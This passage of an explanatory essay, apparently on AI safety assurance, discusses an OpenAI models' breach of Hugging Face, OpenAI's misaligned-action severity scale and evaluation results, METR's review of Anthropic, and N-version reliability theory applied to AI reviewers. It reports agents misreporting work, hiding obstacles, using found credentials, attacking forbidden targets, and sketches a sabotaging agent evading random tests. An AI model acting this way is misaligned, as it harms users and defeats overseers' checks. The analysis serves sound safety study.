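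Several safety advocates told Nolan that the breach seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model appeared to qualify and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, agreed on "a plain reading" but saw room for disagreement, because the definition refers to attacks "of all severity levels" and the breach may not have demonstrated the most serious kind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the models had not met the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

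Johnson's caveat applies to only one of the two ways to reach Critical. The other doesn't mention severity levels, although people could still argue over whether the attack was new and how well Hugging Face had defended itself.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated a different model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. It said that Astra was the first model to receive that rating and had played no part in the breach, which implies that neither of the models involved had the rating. Yet after the breach OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen security, which is close to what a Critical rating would have required. OpenAI wrote the threshold and decides when a model has met it, so outsiders had no way to settle whether the models involved in the breach had done so.

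The breach would also get very different ratings on the other scales. Nolan mentions no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so under California's law the breach would be a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Under the escalation proposal, it would probably go straight to "escalate", because a developer had lost control of its models. The harm was modest, and the concern was what the same behaviour could do elsewhere.

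### Numbered levels for misaligned actions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses another scale, which rates each action a model takes from 0 to 4. The lower levels cover faults such as overstating confidence or success. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or uploading sensitive files to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

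The scale grades acts by how objectionable they are up to level 3, but level 4 depends on whether a harmful plan lies behind the act. A small step in such a plan should therefore rank above a large but careless deletion. Level 4 is the only grade that describes a flaw directly, and it is the hardest to assign because someone has to infer a plan from what may be one harmless-looking step.

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last step of each conversation and had both models redo it, while another AI system simulated the results of their commands.

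| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a level 1 or 2 flag | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |

Astra had 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common. The models may not have behaved as they would in real work. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This is reassuring, though it cannot account for suspicions a model did not write down.

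The absence of level 4 flags is weaker evidence than it looks. By the formula for failure-free testing, zero events in 54,218 tasks can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 18,000. An agent handling a million tasks a day could take around fifty level 4 actions daily and still be consistent with that result. The calculation assumes that OpenAI would have recognised any level 4 action.

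In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work.

### How one flaw can collect many low grades

If a coding agent reports a check it never ran, the false report would usually be rated low severity on OpenAI's scale, because the company lists overclaiming as an example of that level. That rating may be fair for the act, but whether it also fits the flaw behind it depends on what else the flaw can cause.

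OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to eagerness to finish the task combined with a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It says this can lead a model to misreport its results, take destructive actions carelessly or work around restrictions. Such behaviour is occasionally much more severe, according to the company, which gives the Hugging Face breach as the example. If OpenAI is right, the same tendency can lead to both an exaggerated progress report and an intrusion into another company.

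The grade depends heavily on the circumstances. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret credential in its settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking. If no credential had been available, the same eagerness might have led only to an overconfident diagnosis, at level 1 or 2.

Astra had roughly 217 tasks with low-level flags for every flag at level 3. Over a million tasks, it would produce about 630 actions at level 3. A customer who tried it on a thousand similar tasks should expect about 136 low-level flags and would have a 53% chance of seeing none at level 3, so they might reasonably conclude that the model's faults were small.

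The low and high grades may still have different causes. OpenAI sorts misaligned behaviour into eleven categories, and an agent could have a harmless habit of exaggerating and an unrelated, dangerous habit of using other people's credentials. In that case, a large number of exaggerations would not predict anything worse. The counts would look the same whether or not the behaviours shared a cause, so finding out would take an investigation of causes, like the one the EU's Code of Practice requires after a serious incident.

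A fall in the counts is ambiguous for the same reason. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra improved most in tests resembling the Hugging Face breach. In one of these, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In simulated office work with the instructions users get by default, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell only from 8.0% to 3.0%. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had suppressed one symptom and left much of the cause in place. However, OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate the forbidden-target test, and the rate in office work fell further without the default instructions, from 18.8% to 3.4%. So the evidence that the fix was narrow is suggestive at best.

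The UK AI Security Institute's tests, which OpenAI includes in its system card, give a better idea of what remained. The institute set Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might behave better in reality. But the difference between the two results fits OpenAI's own description of a model that treats whatever is not prohibited as permitted. A clear prohibition made the failures rare without removing the flaw, so they were much more common when the instructions left the prohibition out.

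### When a flaw is tolerable because the model is limited

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The evaluation group METR examined that claim in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

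According to METR, the harm from any flaws in these models was probably bounded, but it was doubtful that anyone would notice a more dangerous flaw in time. The bound came from the models' limited capability, not from a deliberate design. An engineer who limits an insulin pump's dose knows the limit will remain after the next software update. Limited capability offers no such assurance, because developers are working to make models more capable, and the same flaw can do more damage in a stronger model.

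That can happen quickly. OpenAI rated its leading public model High for cybersecurity in July 2026 and had rated the next one Critical by September. A developer that relies on its models' limits would have to reconsider every known flaw, including those only ever rated level 1, each time it trained a stronger model.

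## Probability models of versions that fail together

A developer who can't count on a model's limits has to rely on safeguards, and needs to know how likely they are to fail together. Reliability engineers often express the dependence between hardware failures as a single number estimated from experience. In the 1980s, software researchers developed probability models that explain why separately written programs fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

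### The beta factor

The *beta-factor model* divides each part's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that strike every part at once, such as a flood in the room that houses them all. The rest strike each part separately. If each part fails with probability *p*, the chance that two parts both fail is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

Suppose each of two parts fails with probability *p* = 0.001, and a fraction β = 0.1 of its failures come from causes that make all the parts fail together. Shared causes then contribute 0.0001 to the probability that both parts fail, and separate causes contribute 0.00000081. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times what the product rule predicts, and over 99% of it comes from shared causes. Adding a third part would reduce the total by less than 1%. Lowering β to 0.01, perhaps by moving one part to another building, would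 reduce it about ninefold.

According to *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, an article by the safety consultancy exida, IEC 61508 puts β between 0.005 and 0.05 for programmable electronics and between 0.01 and 0.1 for field equipment. But the annex that sets out the standard's method covers only "hardware-related" common cause failures. For two copies of the same conventional program that receive the same inputs, β is 1. For two separately written programs, β could have almost any value, and the model provides no way to calculate it. The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every part.

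### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Suppose a great many programmers each wrote a program to the same specification. On an easy input nearly all the programs would be right, but on a hard one, such as 29 February, a sizeable share might be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, wrote θ(*x*) for the share that fails on input *x*. They treated each version in a redundant system as a random pick from this population, which means that one team's choices have no influence on another's. The chance that two versions fail together then follows in three steps:

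1. On a given input *x*, each version fails with probability θ(*x*). Because the picks are separate, both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so we average over all inputs according to how often they occur. Writing E for this average, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is defined as E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

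P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product rule. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Separate development therefore doesn't produce independent failures, even if the teams never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that advocates of diverse software might regard such complete separation as an unrealisable ideal.

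The versions fail independently on any particular input. But if we see one version fail without knowing the input, the failure is evidence that the input was hard, so the other version is more likely to fail than usual. Its chance of failing rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If each condition is equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

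Inputs can also be hard for reasons unrelated to what programmers misunderstand. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, considers programs that raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If one condition is true, the alarm sounds even if the program miscalculates another, so the mistake matters only when no condition is true. If no condition is true on one input in a hundred, two programs with unrelated mistakes will fail together about a hundred times as often as the product rule predicts, because the same inputs expose both mistakes.

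### Voting when the average failure rate is the same

When three versions vote, the system fails if at least two are wrong. On an input with difficulty θ, that happens with probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³.

In each column of the table, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. Only the spread of difficulty differs.

| | θ = 0.005 on every input | θ = 0.1 on 5% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere |
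|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.000025 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Vote of three fails | 0.000075 | 0.0014 | 0.005 |
| Vote of five fails | 0.0000012 | 0.00043 | 0.005 |

The left-hand column shows the independent case, in which a majority vote of three versions fails about 67 times less often than a single version. With moderately hard inputs, the improvement is less than fourfold. With very hard inputs, voting doesn't help, because half of all programs get those inputs wrong and a majority is as likely to be wrong as right, however many versions vote.

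If the proportion of programs that fail on an input, θ, is more than one half, voting raises the chance of failure on that input. For example, if θ is 0.8 on 0.625% of inputs and zero on the rest, a single version fails at a rate of 0.005, but a majority vote of three fails at 0.0056. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is on average at least as good as a single version if θ is at most one half on every input. An average θ below one half does not guarantee this.

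They also tried a milder case, in which no input makes more than 10% of programs fail and a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. By the product rule, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. They made up the distribution of difficulty for this example because there was little data, and they assumed that the voting mechanism never fails.

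Letting either of two programs act alone works better on very hard inputs. In some reactor protection systems, for example, either program can trigger a shutdown, so the protection fails only if both miss the danger. With θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs, this halves the failure rate from 0.005 to 0.0025. But either program can also shut the reactor down needlessly. A reviewing agent that can block a coding agent's work gives similar protection, but it can also block work needlessly.

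A single version fails equally often in all three columns, so testers can tell the columns apart only by running several versions on the same inputs and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

### Using different development methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that all versions come from the same population. A manager might make two teams use different programming languages or test their work in different ways, so that they find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B,

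P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the *covariance*, which is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Since a covariance can be negative, versions from different methods could in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

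Suppose methods A and B each have θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs (their hard inputs) and θ = 0 on the rest. If the methods have no hard inputs in common, their versions never fail together. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, their versions fail together with probability 0.00025. This is a tenth of the probability for two versions from the same method, but ten times the probability if the versions failed independently. The methods would have to share only 1% of their hard inputs to match independence.

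Bishop describes a real case of negatively correlated failures. Two programs for a reactor protection system had faults in similar functions. When they failed, one function always produced a 1 and the other always produced a 0, so they could never both be wrong about the same yes-or-no question. But researchers learned this by analysing the faults, which designers don't know about in advance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They thought a positive covariance was more likely, and regarded Eckhardt and Lee's result as the pessimistic extreme.

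Diversity can even make a vote less reliable. Suppose three rare kinds of input each make up 0.25% of the total, and versions from each of three methods always fail on a different two of these kinds. Every version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. But in a vote among one version from each method, two of the three versions fail on each rare kind, so the vote fails on 0.75% of inputs. A vote among three versions from a single method would fail on only 0.5%. Pairing versions from two very different methods can also be worse than using two versions from the better method, if the other method is much less reliable.

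### What to measure in AI systems

These formulas could apply to a coding agent and the agent that reviews its work. For two particular programs, Littlewood and colleagues show that the chance of joint failure is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures across inputs. To measure that covariance, a developer would need tasks in the same proportions as in real use, a reliable verdict on each result, and a record of which system failed on which task, not just each system's overall score.

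Language models also break Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that a program either always fails or always succeeds on a given input (van der Meulen, 2008, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*). A language model may fail at a task once and then succeed. To estimate how often both systems fail together, testers would have to repeat each task to estimate each system's failure rate, multiply the two rates for that task, and then average the products over tasks. This could still understate the risk when a reviewer reads the first agent's report, since a persuasive report might cause the reviewer to miss the fault.

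Estimating θ itself used to be almost impossible because it requires many versions of the same program. Van der Meulen did it using a collection of over 2.5 million programs from a programming competition website. Coding agents now make versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 usable programs for one specification and found that they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But the models that write such programs share training data and are often related to one another, so the programs are not a random sample from a wide population.

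In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measure how much this dependence reduces the benefit of voting. They divide the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have brought. For programs by twelve language models on 224 problems, the ratio was 0.44 with five versions. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most programs, so 0.44 may not hold for everyday programming.

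A developer who can't estimate difficulty task by task could sort tasks into groups. Take the earlier example of a coding agent that makes up a test result in 1% of tasks and a reviewer that misses 1% of made-up results. Suppose both rates are 0.1% on routine tasks, which make up nine-tenths of the work, and 9.1% on the rest. Multiplying within each group gives

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083.

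A false report would get through about once in 1,200 tasks, compared with once in 10,000 if the errors were independent. The true rate is probably higher, because difficulty also varies within each group.

Developers would have to repeat these measurements for new models. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, compared data from two experiments and found that as versions became more reliable, the benefit of voting tended to grow in one and shrink in the other. For AI agents, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors, which implies a positive covariance. It lists as an open question whether the agents' layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

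### Why averages hide the rare input

All of these averages weight an input by how often it occurs, not by how much harm a failure would do. Suppose that on one input in a million, 90% of versions recommend a lethal dose. This adds less than 0.000001 to the average failure rate, which no ordinary test would detect. Yet a majority vote of three versions would fail on that input 97% of the time. A service that handled a million requests a day would recommend a lethal dose about once a day. A developer would therefore need to estimate joint failures separately for the inputs where a failure would be catastrophic, which often have the least data.

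An average success rate can also make repeated attempts look more effective than they are. Suppose a model solves half the problems on its first try. If every problem were equally hard, only about one in a thousand would remain unsolved after ten tries. But if the problems' success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average would still be one half and about 9% would remain unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version of this result. The benefit of many attempts depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero.

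The rarest inputs may not appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely the model is to respond to each test request with the unwanted behaviour. Developers can then see how this probability rises from the riskiest 1% of requests to the riskiest 0.1%, and extrapolate to the riskiest 0.001%. The forecasts depend on which requests are in the test, so they would probably miss a behaviour with a very specific trigger, such as a particular password, if no test request came close to it.

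The models also assume that inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. An attacker would search for an input that defeats every safeguard and use it repeatedly, so the highest value of θ would matter more than the average. Strategic deception would also make the measurements unreliable, since θ could be much lower in tests than in real use.

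## Experiments with independently written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how separately written programs could fail together, but not how often they do. To find out, researchers have to run many programs written for the same task on the same inputs. They did this with programs written by students in the 1980s and by coding agents in 2026.

### Twenty-seven programs for a missile interceptor

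In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions about the specification by email to avoid giving accidental hints in conversation.

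The program was the decision-making part of a simple anti-missile system. It received up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It also had to output 240 intermediate results. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

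Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Every program got a different set, because using the same set might have filtered out mistakes that the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results was wrong.

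Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on a software engineering blog. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Distance between the programmers did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too.

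One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can work this out from the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is between the other two and zero when it is at one end. More than one student checked for only one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the surrounding code differed. The first program failed whenever the second did.

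Knight and Leveson blamed this mistake on a poor grasp of geometry, not on the specification. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offered is that compilers and tests tend to catch one person's slips, such as a wrong variable name, but miss misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing reduces the number of defects, but those that remain are more likely to be shared across programs.

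Voting still helped. From the same data, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a single program failed on an average of 698 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the same programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### The proponents' objections

Engineers were already relying on N-version programming. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. Knight and Leveson advised against using the method in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. But they stressed that their result might not extend to other programs and did not show that the method never worked.

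Most of the criticism came from Avižienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in 1978, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avižienis wrote that the results reflected "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that their critics had also used students, whose programs were no better. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment of Kelly's, although his inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Professional experience did not obviously help. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of it wrote a program whose failures overlapped with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

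Joseph considered 200 test cases far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of what life-critical software needs. But they said the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 cases only screened out unusable ones. They also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. People who write tests may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

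Avižienis and Lyu had run their own experiment with six programs and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which the critics had not tested statistically. The same mistake need not make programs fail together. Four of the 27 students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because the arithmetic has limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but made programs fail together only eight times. But some programs failed together because of faults in unrelated parts of the code.

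Joseph also argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if a majority of programs are wrong in the same way. If they are wrong in different ways, the system can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed. Who is right depends on what the system can do next. The Gothenburg signals turn red if the two programs disagree, which is safe, but an aeroplane's flight controls cannot simply stop.

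Finally, the critics said that a six-page specification left little room for different designs, while their own was 64 pages long. According to the reply, the critics' specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less freedom.

Knight and Leveson had the better argument on the narrow question of whether the programs failed independently, because only they had tested it. But their critics could still have been right that a more disciplined process would reduce coincident failures.

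### Twenty programs for NASA, and thirty-four more in Hong Kong

A larger project sponsored by NASA soon provided evidence on this. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. The researchers included Knight and one of his critics, Kelly. Knight and Leveson say that the development method closely resembled the one their critics recommended, and that the team reached the same conclusion they had.

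Each version of the program estimated an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, mounted in pairs on four faces of a half-octahedron, and had to cope with broken sensors. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, reported how many versions failed on each of 920,746 inputs. At least two versions failed together on 21,545 inputs, compared with about 2,700 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. As many as eight failed on the same input.

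Some of these failures came from shared misunderstandings. To find a broken sensor, the program compared the readings from each pair of the four faces, making six comparisons. Five programs, from three universities, mishandled the case where four of the six comparisons showed a disagreement. Their programmers had generally assumed this could not happen.

But shared misunderstandings explained fewer than half of the pairs. Walker and Caglayan attributed coincident failures to related mistakes in 14 pairs of programs and to unrelated mistakes in 17 others. In many cases the same unusual inputs, such as badly misaligned sensors, exposed both mistakes. The two least reliable programs failed together on over 20,000 inputs. They shared one mistake, but it never made both fail on the same input, so their joint failures came from other faults.

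Some evidence also supported the proponents. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing of twenty such programs revealed 61 faults, fewer than 12% of which were correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial and easy to catch. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification, so a clearer specification might have prevented them.

In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) had 34 teams of students in Hong Kong write programs from a corrected version of NASA's specification. Thirty of the programs never failed on 100,000 inputs. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, but only 57 inputs caused two programs to fail together, and none caused three to fail.

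The product rule predicts about 63 such inputs, so the total looks consistent with independent failures, but the counts for individual pairs do not. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, instead of the predicted eight or so. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, instead of the predicted 17 or so. The second pair appears to show negative covariance, like the reactor programs that Bishop described. With only four failing programs, though, it is hard to tell whether the better specification produced this result or the teams were lucky.

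Cai and colleagues estimated that three programs voting together would fail 900 to 20,000 times less often than a single program. That is probably too high, because they counted each coincident failure in only one group of three, while any two of the 34 programs belong to 32 such groups. Counting all 32 gives an improvement of about 450-fold, which is still the largest in any of these experiments.

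### Three ordinary programs or one good one

A customer who pays for three programs could instead spend the money on one better program. Hatton (1997) argued that several diverse versions are significantly better than one state-of-the-art version, especially where failure is expensive. In his view, voting is worthwhile if it reduces failures by more than the best available development methods would, even if the versions don't fail independently.

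In a reply to Hatton that borrowed his title, Littlewood and colleagues compared how the gain from voting changed as programs improved. They simulated better programming by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data. The gain fell from 19-fold to 11-fold without the worst program and to 7-fold without the worst four, but rose to 92-fold without the worst fifteen. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on how many sensors had failed, and was smallest where single programs were most reliable. A customer could not have known which of these gains to expect.

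In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports his argument that a developer with a fixed budget should almost always spend it all on one reliable program. That advice depends on versions being expensive, and they no longer are when a coding agent can write them.

### The same experiment with coding agents

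In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They ran 23 language models in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 configurations got the original specification and one attempt. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200-case entry test. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required file, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

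Of the 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence, because one very unreliable program raises the expected number. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31, while at least 419 inputs with coincident failures remain.

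The table compares the four experiments. Some of its figures, including the NASA and Hong Kong predictions, are calculated from the published failure counts.

| | Knight and Leveson | Eckhardt and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 | 34 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 7 | 30 | 27 |
| Test inputs | 1,000,000 | 920,746 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
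| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 21,545 | 57 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | 127 | About 2,700 | 63 | 115 |
| Most programs failing at once | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Worst program's share of all failures | 51% | 55% | 58% | 56% |

Programs written with different companies' tools still failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems, and in 81 they were written in different programming languages. Judging from the published counts, eighteen programs, more than a third of the total, failed on the same 419 inputs.

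The main cause was a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the fifteen conditions require. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs found the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in line. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses them all, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle would therefore wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

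Nobody knows why so many models used this shortcut, though their overlapping training data may have contributed. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so some models may have been trained on it or on solutions to it.

### How much voting helped the agents

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful despite the shared failures. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs in a million, and a group of three failed on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

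Most of that improvement comes from outvoting one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for 56% of all single-program failures. Without it, the average drops to about 173 failures for a single program but only to about 123 for a vote of three, so the gain shrinks from threefold to 1.4-fold.

Eighteen programs shared a mistake that made them fail on the same 419 inputs. On average, a single program failed 157 times on these inputs and 230 times on others. Voting eliminated nearly all of the failures on other inputs, but reduced the average on these 419 only from 157 to 131. If at least two programs in a group had the shared mistake, the group failed on all 419 inputs, just as one of those programs would have on its own. Nearly a third of the groups had at least two such programs.

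More testing could have removed the worst program with less effort. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. Catching the circle mistake with 95% confidence would take about 7,000 tests. But testing, unlike voting, requires knowing the right answers.

Larger votes fail less often here, though the improvement is slow at first. A vote of five would fail about 111 times in a million. A vote of all 48 would never have failed in this experiment, since no more than 18 programs were wrong at once. A vote that large is practical only with cheap coding agents, and it still depends on most of the programs being right.

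A developer might instead have picked one good supplier. Eleven programs from OpenAI Codex passed the entry test, and none of them failed on any of the million inputs. But the developer could not have identified them as the best from the entry test alone, because programs from all five systems had passed it.

### Mistakes in the specification, and agents with aims

Knight and Leveson, like Ron and colleagues, judged programs by comparing them with a reference program written to the same specification, so their experiments measured how well the programs followed it. If Knight and Leveson's specification had described the wrong launch conditions, 27 programs that followed it perfectly would all have launched interceptors at the wrong objects, and the researchers would have recorded no failures.

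A fault in a program can be hard to distinguish from a fault in the specification. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle in a way that is mathematically equivalent to the reference program's method, but gave different answers when rounding mattered. The specification did not make clear which method to use, and the researchers counted the differences as failures. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too strong, because the circle mistake was the main error, and whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer.

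Giving each team a different specification might reveal more. Shape of Code says that people often suspect the shared specification of causing shared mistakes, but that there appears to be no published study testing this. Kelly and Avižienis used three specifications in different languages, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that one person had written all three, so any misunderstanding of the task could have entered every version.

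Like ordinary bugs, the faults in these experiments could be repaired, and Knight and Leveson corrected all 45. Correcting the circle mistake in an agent's program is just as straightforward, but it doesn't change the model that wrote the program, which may make the same mistake again.

None of the programs had aims of its own, and each gave the same answers whether or not anyone was testing it. An agent that wanted to sabotage the interceptor could write a program that failed only on one exact arrangement of radar echoes, and a million random inputs would almost certainly miss it. Several agents with the same aim could choose the same arrangement, and a vote among their programs would then fail on that arrangement.

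## Measurements of shared errors among language models

The coding agents that confused two kinds of circle all worked from the same specification. Researchers have compared many models' answers to thousands of questions to find out whether language models share mistakes more generally. Models from different companies often get the same questions wrong in the same way, which limits the errors one model can catch when checking another.

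### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. The data covered 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 on Stanford's HELM.

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time on HELM questions, which have three wrong options, and a ninth of the time on most Hugging Face questions, which have nine.

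| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, if choosing at random | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Pairs that matched more often than chance | 97.5% | 100% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | No data | +0.08 |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.14 | +0.05 |

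On HELM, the similarity of two models' mistakes depended far more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

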